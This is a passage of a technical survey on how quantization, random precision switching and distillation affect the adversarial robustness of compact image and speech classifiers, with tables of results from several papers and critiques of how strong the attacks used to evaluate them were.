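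A single gradient step is a weak attack, and the advantage nearly disappeared under a stronger one. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, the ordinarily trained full-precision network scored 1%, and a network with the penalty and 1-bit activations scored 4%. Defensive Quantization is therefore not a defence by itself. It was more useful combined with adversarial training on PGD examples, where it raised the scores from 86.6/44 to 87.5/50. Lin and colleagues don't report results for the penalty without rounding in that experiment, so the six-point gain could come mainly from the penalty.

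### Rounding a finished robust network

Post-training quantization takes the least work. The engineer runs a few images through a trained network to find the range of its activations, chooses a grid for each layer and rounds. With $b$ bits and a range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, the spacing is

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{2^b-1}.$$

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a grid that is symmetric around zero would waste half its levels. For activations between 0 and 5.1, eight bits give a spacing of 0.02 if the grid starts at zero and 0.04 if it starts at −5.1. Weights can be positive or negative, so a symmetric grid suits them.

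Eight bits are usually enough to preserve both clean and robust accuracy. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights and activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to eight bits. Clean accuracy went from 85.72% to 85.64%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 went from 57.22% to 58.08%. The robust accuracies have standard deviations of 0.9 points, so the gain could be chance. The attack was probably weak, because the early-stopped ResNet-18 of Rice and colleagues reached only 53% under ten-step PGD after much longer training, but the comparison is still useful because the attack was the same before and after rounding.

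The spacing of quantization levels matters more at four bits. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, used a method that places levels closer together where values are more common. Their adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 77.06% clean accuracy and 46.43% accuracy under PGD at full precision, compared with 76.16% and 47.84% with 4-bit weights and activations. An ordinarily trained ResNet-20 lost more clean accuracy, falling from 92.15% to 87.91%.

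Rounding weights to an evenly spaced 3-bit grid reduced accuracy far more. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, Song, Fallon and Li (2020) rounded only the weights of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network fell from 87.27% to 19.84% on clean images and from 66.80% to 17.90% under PGD. An ordinarily trained network fell from 95.00% to 47.92% on clean images. On MNIST, the ordinary network lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, while the robust one fell from 98.40% to 42.69%.

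Song and colleagues explain the problem by writing the change in a layer's output as

$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\Delta x) - Wx = W\Delta x + \Delta W x + \Delta W \Delta x .$$

The first term comes from the attack, the second from rounding the weights, and the third is usually small. Adversarial training reduces the effect of the first term but not the second. They measured the second term by the largest singular value of $\Delta W$, which was above 2 in the last layer of the robust CIFAR-10 network and lower in the last layers of the other networks. However, this measure isn't scaled by the size of the weights, so it is twice as large for a layer with weights twice as large, even if rounding distorts the layer's output by the same proportion.

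A coarse grid may be a simpler explanation. If a layer's largest weight is 0.9, three bits give a spacing of 0.3, and every weight below 0.15 in magnitude becomes zero. A few large weights can cause most of the others to round to zero. With eight bits, only weights below about 0.0035 become zero. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) also describes larger rounding losses in adversarially trained networks, but reports that choosing the quantization settings carefully recovered much of their robustness.

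Rounding can change many individual predictions even when accuracy barely falls. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) rounded the weights of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks to six bits. Accuracy fell by only 0.29 points, but 5.3% of the predictions on held-out images changed, as did 24.5% of those close to a decision boundary. If rounding changes no logit by more than $\eta$, a correct prediction stays correct if its logit exceeds all others by more than $2\eta$. An attack shrinks this margin, so rounding probably changes more predictions on attacked images than on clean ones. Robust accuracy can stay similar after rounding even if many predictions change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

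Engineers often fine-tune a quantized network on clean images, but this removes most of its robustness. In tests by Thorsteinsson and colleagues, it raised the 8-bit ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 85.64% to 90.75% but cut its robust accuracy from 58.08% to 3.98%.

### Quantization-aware adversarial training

Quantization-aware adversarial training lets the network adapt to the rounding and the attack together. The program stores the weights at full precision and repeats these steps for each batch of images.

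1. **Round.** It rounds a copy of the weights. During the forward pass it also rounds each layer's activations, after the ReLU.
2. **Attack.** It runs PGD against the rounded network, since this is the network that an attacker will face.
3. **Compute gradients.** It computes the loss of the rounded network on the perturbed images and passes the gradients back with the straight-through estimator.
4. **Update.** It applies the gradients to the full-precision weights.

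The program keeps only the rounded weights at the end, so step 2 should attack the rounded network. Perturbations computed on the full-precision copy would exploit the weaknesses of a different network and might work less well on the rounded one.

The range of the activation grid can also be learned. PACT, the method that Li and colleagues used, gives each layer a trainable upper limit $\alpha$ and computes

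$$\hat a = \frac{\alpha}{2^b-1}\;\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{2^b-1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{clip}(a,0,\alpha)\right).$$

With two bits and $\alpha = 6$, the levels are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and an activation of 0.6 rounds to 0. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the levels are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the same activation rounds to 0.5. The lower limit gives finer levels but makes all activations above 1.5 identical. An attacker gains nothing by raising such an activation further, but the network also loses the information about how far it exceeded 1.5.

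The straight-through estimator treats the derivative of $\hat a$ with respect to $a$ as one between 0 and $\alpha$, and as zero outside that range. The derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero for activations below $\alpha$ and one for those above it. Training therefore raises $\alpha$ when larger outputs from the clipped activations would reduce the loss under attack, and lowers it when smaller outputs would.

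The starting weights matter a lot. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with weights and activations at the same bit width, either for 60 epochs starting from trained weights or for 200 epochs starting from random weights. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The last row shows the same training without rounding.

| Bits | Robust network, rounded afterwards | Adversarial, from robust weights | Adversarial, from random weights | Adversarial, from ordinarily trained weights | Ordinary, from robust weights |
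|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.16/47.84 | 76.18/48.48 | 72.17/45.83 | 64.95/50.29 | 88.95/0.10 |
| 6 | 76.95/47.74 | 77.62/47.57 | 74.04/46.48 | 67.51/37.14 | 90.28/0.13 |
| 8 | 76.95/46.58 | 77.41/47.36 | 74.41/46.79 | 67.23/36.89 | 90.48/0.03 |
| Full precision | 77.06/46.43 | 77.46/46.34 | 76.30/46.83 | 70.65/41.25 | 90.93/0.00 |

Starting from robust weights gave the best combination of clean and robust accuracy at every bit width. However, its robust accuracy was at most 0.8 points higher than that of simple rounding, which is hardly more than the sampling error, and every update took eight forward and backward passes instead of one. The 50.29% robust accuracy from ordinarily trained weights at four bits is doubtful, because it is 13 points above the 6-bit result even though clean accuracy is lower. The rounding may have weakened the attack. Li and colleagues write that the robustness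 of networks rounded after training falls as the bit width decreases, but in their table it rises by 1.4 points.

The starting weights mattered even more when Li and colleagues replaced the adversarial training with attack-free distillation from a robust full-precision network. At eight bits, students that started from robust weights reached 48.16%, compared with 34.75% from random weights and 18.52% from ordinarily trained ones. With only 1% of the training images, a 6-bit student that started from robust weights still scored 76.45/47.93, so most of its robustness probably came from those weights.

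Thorsteinsson and colleagues also found no benefit from quantization-aware training at eight bits. Their ResNet-18 scored 83.19/55.38 with it, 2.7 points lower in robust accuracy than with simple rounding. At four bits, it preserved accuracy better on the ResNet-18 but failed on a small 8-layer network for Fashion-MNIST.

### Results from eight bits to one

The next table lists the main results for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. All the attacks are versions of PGD but differ in strength, so the meaningful comparison is between the last two columns of each row.

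| Bits | Rounded part | Network and method | Full precision | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | weights and activations | ResNet-18, rounded after training (Thorsteinsson and colleagues) | 85.72/57.22 | 85.64/58.08 |
| 4 | weights and activations | ResNet-20, quantization-aware (Li and colleagues) | 77.46/46.34 | 76.18/48.48 |
| 3 | weights | wide ResNet, rounded after training (Song and colleagues) | 87.27/66.80 | 19.84/17.90 |
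| 2 | activations | ResNet-18, quantization-aware (Lin and colleagues) | 83.47/50.51 | 78.97/48.90 |
| 2 | weights and activations | ResNet-20, quantization-aware (Li and colleagues) | 77.46/46.34 | training failed |
| 1 | activations | wide ResNet, quantization-aware with penalty (Lin and colleagues) | 86.6/44 | 87.5/50 |

The two results at two bits suggest that the network's size matters. A ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million weights, compared with 11 million in a ResNet-18. With two bits for weights and activations, the ResNet-20 reached 86.99% accuracy after ordinary training from random weights, but adversarial training did not converge from any of the three starting points. Similarly, the small MNIST networks learned the digits in ordinary training but got stuck in adversarial training. The ResNet-18 also kept its weights at full precision, which makes the task easier. Nobody in these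 studies tried a gradually increasing attack on the 2-bit ResNet-20, so the failure may come partly from the training schedule.

The 1-bit result is encouraging, but its full-precision baseline was trained without the penalty. A wide ResNet also has so many activations that it can lose a lot of detail in each one.

One-bit weights are easier to train than one might expect from the 3-bit collapse, if the network learns with them from the start. Liu, Zhao and colleagues pruned networks of random signs, which have one-bit weights, and the pruned networks keep a useful level of robustness under AutoAttack. However, the activations in these networks are not binary.

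Early evidence on networks with one-bit weights and activations is harder to interpret. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, reported that these networks were more robust than full-precision networks against some attacks and about equally robust in the worst case. They warned that binary networks without a scaling factor can mask gradients. They also found that randomly sampling one layer's weights, with learned probabilities, sharply weakened attacks with many steps. Lin and colleagues object that such randomness disrupts the attack's gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

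Work on very low precision has since moved to other kinds of attack. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) covers training against adversarial patches, which can change the pixels in a small region of the image by large amounts. At two bits, its method lowered the attack's success rate by over 20% compared with one earlier defence and over 50% compared with another. These results don't transfer to budgets such as 8/255, where the attacker can change every pixel slightly.

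### Why studies disagree about low precision

Pavlitska and colleagues found that some studies of quantization without adversarial training reported better robustness and others reported worse, while several studies with adversarial training reported improvements. Differences in what each study rounded, how it trained the network and how large its attacks were explain much of the disagreement.

**Weights and activations.** Li and colleagues trained ResNet-20s on clean images and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 1/255. Rounding only the activations to two bits raised robust accuracy by 33.47 points, while rounding only the weights to two bits raised it by 7.31. Rounding activations can erase a small perturbation, while rounded weights are the same for every input. But rounding activations also interferes more with the gradients the attack needs, so part of the 33-point gain may not be real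 robustness.

**Ordinary and adversarial training.** At 8/255, all the ordinarily trained ResNet-20s of Li and colleagues scored close to 0% under PGD, whatever their precision. The large differences that Lin and colleagues found in ordinary networks at the same budget therefore depend on a weaker, single-step attack, and they are little evidence of how precision affects a robust network. In adversarially trained networks, the changes from rounding to four or more bits are mostly within two points in either direction.

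In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021) trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on clean MNIST images. The networks used weights of 1 to 10 bits and full-precision activations, and were attacked with FGSM at strengths from 0 to 0.5. More bits gave higher accuracy at very small strengths, but above a strength of 0.01 fewer bits did better, and 1-bit weights did best.

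Lin and colleagues found the reverse for activations, where rounding helped against small perturbations and hurt against large ones. Coarse activations erase small perturbations, while coarse weights limit how closely the network can draw its boundaries around the training points. Tight boundaries improve accuracy on clean and barely perturbed images, but larger perturbations cross them more easily.

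Gorsline and colleagues modelled this by dividing the input space into equal regions, with more regions at higher precision. The average Euclidean distance from a point to the nearest boundary is then about

$$\bar\epsilon \approx \frac{1}{2^{\,q+1/2}\; n^{3/2}},$$

where $q$ is the number of weight bits and $n$ the number of inputs. Each extra bit halves the distance. For MNIST, with 784 inputs, the formula gives about 0.000016 even at one bit. The critical strength of 0.01 at every pixel corresponds to a distance of 0.28, so real boundaries are much further from the images than the model assumes. The model can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. The advantage of 1-bit weights was largest with ReLU, and Gorsline and colleagues name gradient masking as a possible reason.

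Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack on a quantized network has to get its gradients some other way. O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, rounded ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks to eight bits and attacked them with gradients from their full-precision versions. Robustness usually rose slightly, but the attack was aimed at a slightly different network, which could explain an increase this small. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, argue that 8-bit networks on small devices have looked robust because standard attacks are poorly suited to them, and show that an adapted attack does much more damage.

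The way the activation function limits its outputs can also cause an attack to miss adversarial examples. Lin and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with 2-bit activations that first pass through a tanh function, which keeps values within a fixed range. It scored 71.03% under PGD, 20 points more than the full-precision network. But adversarial examples made on a separately trained VGG-16 reduced its score to 61.57%, so the direct attack had clearly missed many. With a clipped ReLU instead of tanh, the network scored the 48.90% shown in the table, slightly less than the full-precision network.

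At eight bits, rounding a finished robust network is the sensible default, and there is little reason to do more adversarial training. Rounding is also worth trying at four bits if the quantization grid suits the distribution of the weights. Four-bit weights take up an eighth of the original space, slightly less than the 15% that a network with 90% sparsity needs. If rounding loses too much, quantization-aware adversarial training should start from the robust weights. At two bits or fewer, the safer choice is a larger network with either its weights or its activations at higher precision. If rounding alone appears to make a network much more robust, the attack used to test it may be too weak.

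## Attacks that transfer between precisions, and networks that switch precision

An attacker often has a different version of a network from the one on the device. A company might publish a network with 32-bit weights and install a 4-bit copy in its cameras. This difference protects the cameras less if adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made against one network also fool the other. If examples transfer poorly between bit widths, engineers could also defend a device by having it pick a precision at random for each image.

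### Transfer between separately trained networks

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) trained one CIFAR-10 network at full precision and four more with weights and activations of one to four bits, all without adversarial training. The paper attacked each network with a 100-step attack similar to PGD, at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), and then tested the adversarial examples on the other networks. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, on 1,000 images.

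| Attack made on | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| Full precision | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| 2 bits | 30 | 68 | 6 | 39 | 20 |
| 1 bit | 88 | 66 | 86 | 79 | 86 |

Examples from the full-precision and 2-bit networks transferred only partly, but they still cut the accuracy of every network with at least two bits by more than half. The 1-bit row differs because the attack hardly worked even on the 1-bit network itself. An attack that estimates gradients by querying the network cut the 1-bit network's accuracy to 16%, but the examples it produced left the other networks at 76% to 81%.

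Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations. First, rounding can cancel a perturbation at one precision and keep it at another. Raising an activation from 0.15 to 0.18 changes its rounded value from 0 to 1/3 at two bits, but at three bits both values round to 1/7. Second, the loss gradients of the different networks have a cosine similarity close to zero. Attacks can still transfer, because the cosine similarity of two random directions among the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, and a positive value only slightly larger than that can raise the other network's loss.

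The experiment can't separate the effect of bit width from the effect of training each network separately. In the scratch-ticket experiments of Fu and colleagues, a ticket with 80% sparsity had about 48% accuracy under an attack made on the ticket itself, but 68% under attacks made on another ticket with the same sparsity and a different random seed. Two networks can therefore resist each other's adversarial examples without differing in precision or sparsity. When O'Brien Weiss and colleagues rounded the weights of a finished network to eight bits, attacks made on the full-precision version still worked nearly as well.

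An attacker can also improve transfer by building a copy of the target. Huckelberry and colleagues queried an ordinarily trained 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with 50,000 images, recorded only the predicted classes, and trained a full-precision ResNet-50 to reproduce them. The copy agreed with the 8-bit network on about five predictions out of six. Adversarial examples made on the copy at 8/255 cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, a drop of 47.3 points, while the best attack that queried the network's confidence scores directly lowered it by only 19.7 points. A difference in precision is therefore weak protection against an attacker who can query the device.

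### One set of weights at several bit widths

A device that switches precision can store one set of weights and round them to the bit width it needs, instead of storing a separate network for each. *Double Rounding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues) reports that some earlier methods kept a 32-bit network for this purpose. Storing the weights only at the highest integer precision takes less space. Suppose a device stores a weight as the 8-bit integer 89 and needs a 4-bit version. Dropping the last four bits gives 5, which stands for 5 × 16 = 80. Rounding gives 6, which stands for 6 × 16 = 96 and is slightly closer to 89.

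Normalization layers are harder to share between precisions. During training, they subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They also keep running averages of both for later use, and these depend on the precision. If a channel has the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, its standard deviation is 0.35. Rounding to two bits gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A network that used the 8-bit statistics at two bits would scale this channel wrongly, and the errors could build up over many layers.

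Switchable batch normalization solves this by keeping separate statistics for each precision. A ResNet-18 normalizes about 4,800 channels and stores four numbers for each, so 13 precisions need about 250,000 numbers, which is small compared with the network's 11.2 million weights.

### Training and running at random precision

*Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports that attacks transfer poorly between different precisions of the same adversarially trained network, and proposes choosing the precision at random, in training and at inference, as a defence. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses a closely related method, Random Precision Switch, and presents a chip designed for it. Training follows quantization-aware adversarial training with seven-step PGD, but draws a random bit width for each batch, from 4 to 16 by default. The bit widths share one set of weights, but each has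 its own normalization statistics. After training, the device draws a random bit width for each prediction.

Training at random precisions keeps the network accurate at every bit width. The separate statistics for each bit width also make the versions of the network differ more, which reduces the transfer of attacks between them.

The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, with 20 steps at 8/255 on the small images and 10 steps at 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacker also draws a random bit width from 4 to 16, independently of the device, and attacks the network at that width.

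| Dataset and network | Adversarial training at full precision | With random precision |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.02/51.17 | 82.16/65.15 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32 | 85.25/54.61 | 81.52/66.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.31/27.97 | 56.20/41.74 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 86.81/51.53 | 87.22/61.84 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.21/32.77 | 64.58/42.88 |

Random precision added 10 to 14 points of robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the gain was about half as large for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, whose robust accuracy rose from 47.18% to 54.56%.

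Some of the gain on ImageNet comes from a better network, since clean accuracy rose as well. With single-step adversarial training, random precision raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 55.45% to 63.21% and its robust accuracy from 30.28% to 37.93%. If robust accuracy had risen in proportion to clean accuracy, it would have gained about 4.2 of those 7.7 points. This doesn't explain the gain on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where clean accuracy barely changed.

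The network isn't more robust when the attacker knows its precision, at least at low bit widths. Fu and colleagues found that training and attacking at the same low precision lowered robust accuracy. With 13 bit widths, the attacker guesses the right one once in 13 times. If the ResNet-18's robust accuracy is 51% when the guess is right, the same as the full-precision network's, it must be about 66% when the guess is wrong to average 65.15%. On this estimate, nearly all of the 14-point gain comes from the attacker not knowing the precision.

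Rounding error doesn't fully explain such poor transfer. The team reports that attacks transfer poorly whatever the gap between the two precisions, even before training at random precision. But at 12 and 16 bits, the weights are spaced about 1/2,000 and 1/33,000 of the largest weight apart, so the two versions of a network should compute almost the same function. PGD also pushes most images well past the decision boundary, where a tiny change in the network shouldn't matter. An independent test of transfer between the higher precisions would be a good check on the whole result.

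### A chip for changing bit widths

Ordinary processors gain little from running at 5 or 11 bits, so the defence only saves computation on hardware that supports many precisions. A multiply-accumulate unit in such hardware multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the result to a running sum. Fu and colleagues compared their design with two earlier ones. Stripes handles numbers one bit at a time, so it can run at any precision, but its shifting and adding circuits must be large enough for the highest one. Bit Fusion combines 2-bit multipliers and is faster at low precision, but it supports only 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits, so a 6-bit multiplication takes as long as an 8-bit one.

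The new design groups four small units that each process numbers of up to four bits, one bit at a time. Together they compute a 6-bit product in three cycles and an 8-bit product in four. Shifting and adding take up 39.7% of the unit's area, compared with 67.0% in Bit Fusion, so the new design has more room for arithmetic. In simulations of six networks at four precisions, it processed 1.4 to 2.9 times as many images per second as Bit Fusion and 1.2 to 4.6 times as many as Stripes. It was 1.9 to 7.6 times as energy-efficient as Bit Fusion.

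These figures compare chips, so they don't show that switching saves energy compared with a network fixed at a low precision. If the work grows with the square of the bit width, a network that picks its precision uniformly from 4 to 16 bits does about 1.8 times as much work as one fixed at 8 bits. The device can pick from a narrower range to save energy, but this makes the network somewhat less robust.

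### Switching between scratch tickets

Fu and colleagues applied the same idea to masks. They searched one randomly initialized network for six scratch tickets, which kept between 5% and 30% of the weights, and picked one at random for each prediction. They estimate that the extra masks take up about 3% as much space as the network's parameters.

On CIFAR-10, switching raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD to 63.93%, compared with 50.19% for an adversarially trained dense network, but clean accuracy fell from 81.73% to 77.49%. Under AutoAttack, the switching network scored 51.92% and the dense network 46.39%. Four of the six tickets averaged 44.7% when attacked separately with AutoAttack. A single ticket was therefore slightly less robust than the dense network, and switching added about seven points to the single-ticket average.

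Switching worked just as well with subnetworks of an adversarially trained network, reaching 65.14% accuracy under PGD with seven masks, compared with 64.02% for a similar set of scratch tickets. The method therefore doesn't need scratch tickets, which is useful because later tests of single tickets found much lower robustness.

### What a secret precision is worth

In the table of accuracies below, the attacker chooses the row and the device chooses the column. The first two rows come from the networks of Bernhard and colleagues, who didn't attack both networks at once, so the numbers in the last row are invented.

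| Attack made on | Device runs full precision | Device runs 2 bits | Device picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7 | 32 | 19.5 |
| 2 bits | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Both at once (invented) | 12 | 14 | 13 |

If the device always uses the same precision and the attacker knows which, accuracy is 6% or 7%. If it picks at random, an attacker limited to the attacks in the first two rows cannot push accuracy below 18%. The joint attack is weaker than the best specialized attack in each of the first two columns, but it is the strongest against a random choice, so the first two rows alone overstate the defence.

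More generally, let $Q$ be the set of precisions and $f_q$ the network at precision $q$. If the attacker knows $Q$ but not the draw, accuracy under the best possible attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[f_q(x+\delta)=y\big]\right] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f_q(x+\delta)=y\big]\right],$$

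where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one for a correct classification and zero otherwise. The right-hand side is the average accuracy when the attacker knows the precision. The two sides differ only because of images that an attacker can get misclassified at several precisions separately, but not at all of them with one perturbation. Secrecy has a real value only if there are many such images.

### Attacking every precision at once

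Finding the best perturbation for the left-hand side is hard, so researchers use approximations. One is to average the gradients over all the precisions at each PGD step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\sum_{q\in Q}\nabla_\delta L\big(f_q(x+\delta),y\big)\Big).$$

This approach is called expectation over transformation. Another approach averages the networks' outputs and attacks the average as if it were the output of a single network. With 13 precisions, either attack takes about 13 times as much computation as ordinary PGD. Both teams tested such attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

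| Test | Random precision | Random scratch ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without switching, PGD | 51.17 | 50.19 |
| Switching, PGD on one random version | 65.15 | 63.93 |
| Switching, PGD on the averaged output | 60.14 | 59.05 |
| Switching, PGD on the averaged gradient | not tested | 57.59 |
| Baseline without switching, AutoAttack | 47.18 | 46.39 |
| Switching, AutoAttack on one random version | 54.56 | 51.92 |

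Averaging removed 36% of the gain from random precision, leaving about nine points, and 46% of the gain from random tickets, leaving about seven. Both papers present the remaining gain as evidence that the defence still works.

However, the joint attacks were weaker than AutoAttack on a single random version, even though that attack also had no information about the device's choice. The remaining gain could therefore partly reflect a weak attack. A fairer test would use AutoAttack's loss functions and average over all the versions, but neither paper includes one. If averaging shrank the AutoAttack gains by the same proportions as the PGD gains, random precision would still gain about five points and random tickets about three. This is a rough extrapolation, and a better attack could reduce the gains further.

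Averaging losses also has a weakness, because the cross-entropy loss keeps growing after an image has been misclassified. The attack can therefore raise the average by pushing further at precisions where it has already succeeded. Ignoring those precisions would focus the attack on the others. More steps don't fix this. The random-precision network was at 60.08% after 100 steps on the averaged output, almost the same as after 20.

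Fu and colleagues also tested Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, and took the 71.75% accuracy under it as evidence against gradient masking. But when they raised the budget from 8/255 to 12/255, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, compared with 13.7 for the full-precision network. An attack should do much more damage with a 50% larger budget. Bandits compares the network's outputs on slightly different images, and randomly changing the precision between queries adds noise to the comparison. The small drop suggests that the attack failed, and it is weak evidence about how many adversarial examples exist.

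Random choice also gives little protection if the attacker can try again. Suppose a perturbed image fools 4 of the 13 versions. A single attempt succeeds 31% of the time, but ten attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The average accuracy in the table measures only the risk from a single attempt.

### Random precision in speech recognition

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) randomly switched speech recognition networks among the usual 32-bit number format, FP32, and two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. BF16 covers nearly the same range as FP32 but with fewer digits. Switching hardly affected accuracy on clean speech for most of the networks.

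The attacker adds quiet noise to a recording to make the network transcribe it as a chosen sentence. For a German network trained in FP32, attacks made in FP32 produced the exact sentence every time in that format. They failed on 41 of 100 recordings in FP16 and on 89 in BF16, so choosing among the three formats at random stopped about 43% of attacks. But an attack counts as failed even if only one word is wrong, and under random precision the output differed from the attacker's sentence by 12.8% of its words on average.

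The team then optimized the noise for all three formats together, and every attack produced the exact sentence. The joint attack needed only slightly more noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.0 decibels for the FP32-trained German network, compared with 19.0 for the original attack. The invented third row in the payoff table would then be all zeros. The earlier attacks probably transferred poorly in part because their small perturbations ended close to the decision boundary, where small numerical differences can change the output.

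The same team also detected attacks by flagging recordings whose transcripts differed between precision formats. The joint attack reduced this detector to chance. Combining it with a detector that measures the network's uncertainty didn't restore reliable detection, but it forced the attacker to add much more noise, with signal-to-noise ratios between −0.5 and 10 decibels.

These networks had no adversarial training, so the result doesn't carry over directly to robust image classifiers. An ordinary network is easy to fool at every precision, and one perturbation can probably fool it at all of them. The perturbation budget limits an attacker more on a robust network, so more images may have no single perturbation that works at every precision.

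Bernhard and colleagues ran five CIFAR-10 networks of several precisions on each image and gave an answer only if at least four agreed. This rejected 13% of clean images, and 59% of the adversarial examples from the strongest attack on the full-precision network still got through. They note that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows the details of the device.

Nobody seems to have independently re-run the image-classification results with a stronger joint attack. Until someone does, random precision is best treated as a possible small addition to a robust network, worth considering only if the hardware already supports several precisions. Anyone who tries it should first measure the network at each fixed precision, then attack all the precisions together using several loss functions, allowing for repeated attempts if an attacker could make them.

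## Distilling a robust teacher into a small student

Unlike a pruned or quantized network, a distilled student can use an architecture designed for small devices. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) used MobileNetV2, a compact network with about 2.3 million weights, as a student. It needs 187 million multiply-add operations per image, about 1.4% of the 13.3 billion needed by one of their teachers, a WideResNet-34-10.

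### Why matching the teacher on clean images is not enough

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether ordinary distillation, using only clean images, transfers a teacher's robustness to the student. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 76.54/44.46 | 76.13/40.13 |
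| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | MobileNetV2 | 76.54/44.46 | 76.86/38.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | MobileNetV2 | 84.92/56.61 | 85.6/21.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | MobileNetV2 | 84.41/45.75 | 92.49/5.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial training | MobileNetV2 | 59.90/28.36 | 25.54/1.30 |

Some students kept most of the teacher's robustness and others almost none. The distillation loss compares student and teacher only on the training images, so it doesn't penalize a student for being less robust. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on a training image and 0.6 on the worst perturbed version of it. A student that matches the teacher's output on the clean image but gives the correct class only 0.1 on the perturbed one has zero distillation loss for this training image.

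Whether the student becomes robust anyway seems to depend on the teacher's probabilities. The student with 5.46% robust accuracy was eight points more accurate than its teacher on clean images, so it had not copied the teacher's behaviour on new images. The teacher had probably nearly memorized its training images and given them probabilities close to the true labels, which would make distillation almost the same as ordinary training. Adding the true labels to the distillation loss had a similar effect. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the usual classification loss a weight of 0.01, the robust accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student with a ResNet-18 teacher fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. With a weight of 0.05, it fell to 9.65%, and clean accuracy rose to 91.58%.

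The student's starting weights matter too. PwoA also distils on clean images, but its student is a pruned copy of the teacher and so starts out robust. A new small network starts from random weights, so it needs adversarial examples during training.

### Four losses side by side

The main methods all attack the student while training it. They differ in where the label for the attacked image comes from and in the quantity the attack is meant to increase. Let $S$ and $T$ be the probabilities that the student and teacher output, $x$ the clean image, $x'$ the attacked image and $y$ the true label. CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

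| Method | Attack increases | Student minimizes | Label for the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $\mathrm{CE}(y, S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(y, S(x'))$ | true label |
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(y, S(x'))$ | $\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(T_\tau(x), S_\tau(x')) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, S_\tau(x))$ | teacher's output on the clean image |
| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x), S(x'))$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x), S(x')) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x), S(x))$ | teacher's output on the clean image |
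| IAD | $\mathrm{CE}(y, S(x'))$ | $w\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x), S(x')) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), S(x'))$ | teacher's and student's outputs on the clean image |
| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x'), S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x'), S(x'))$ | teacher's output on the attacked image |

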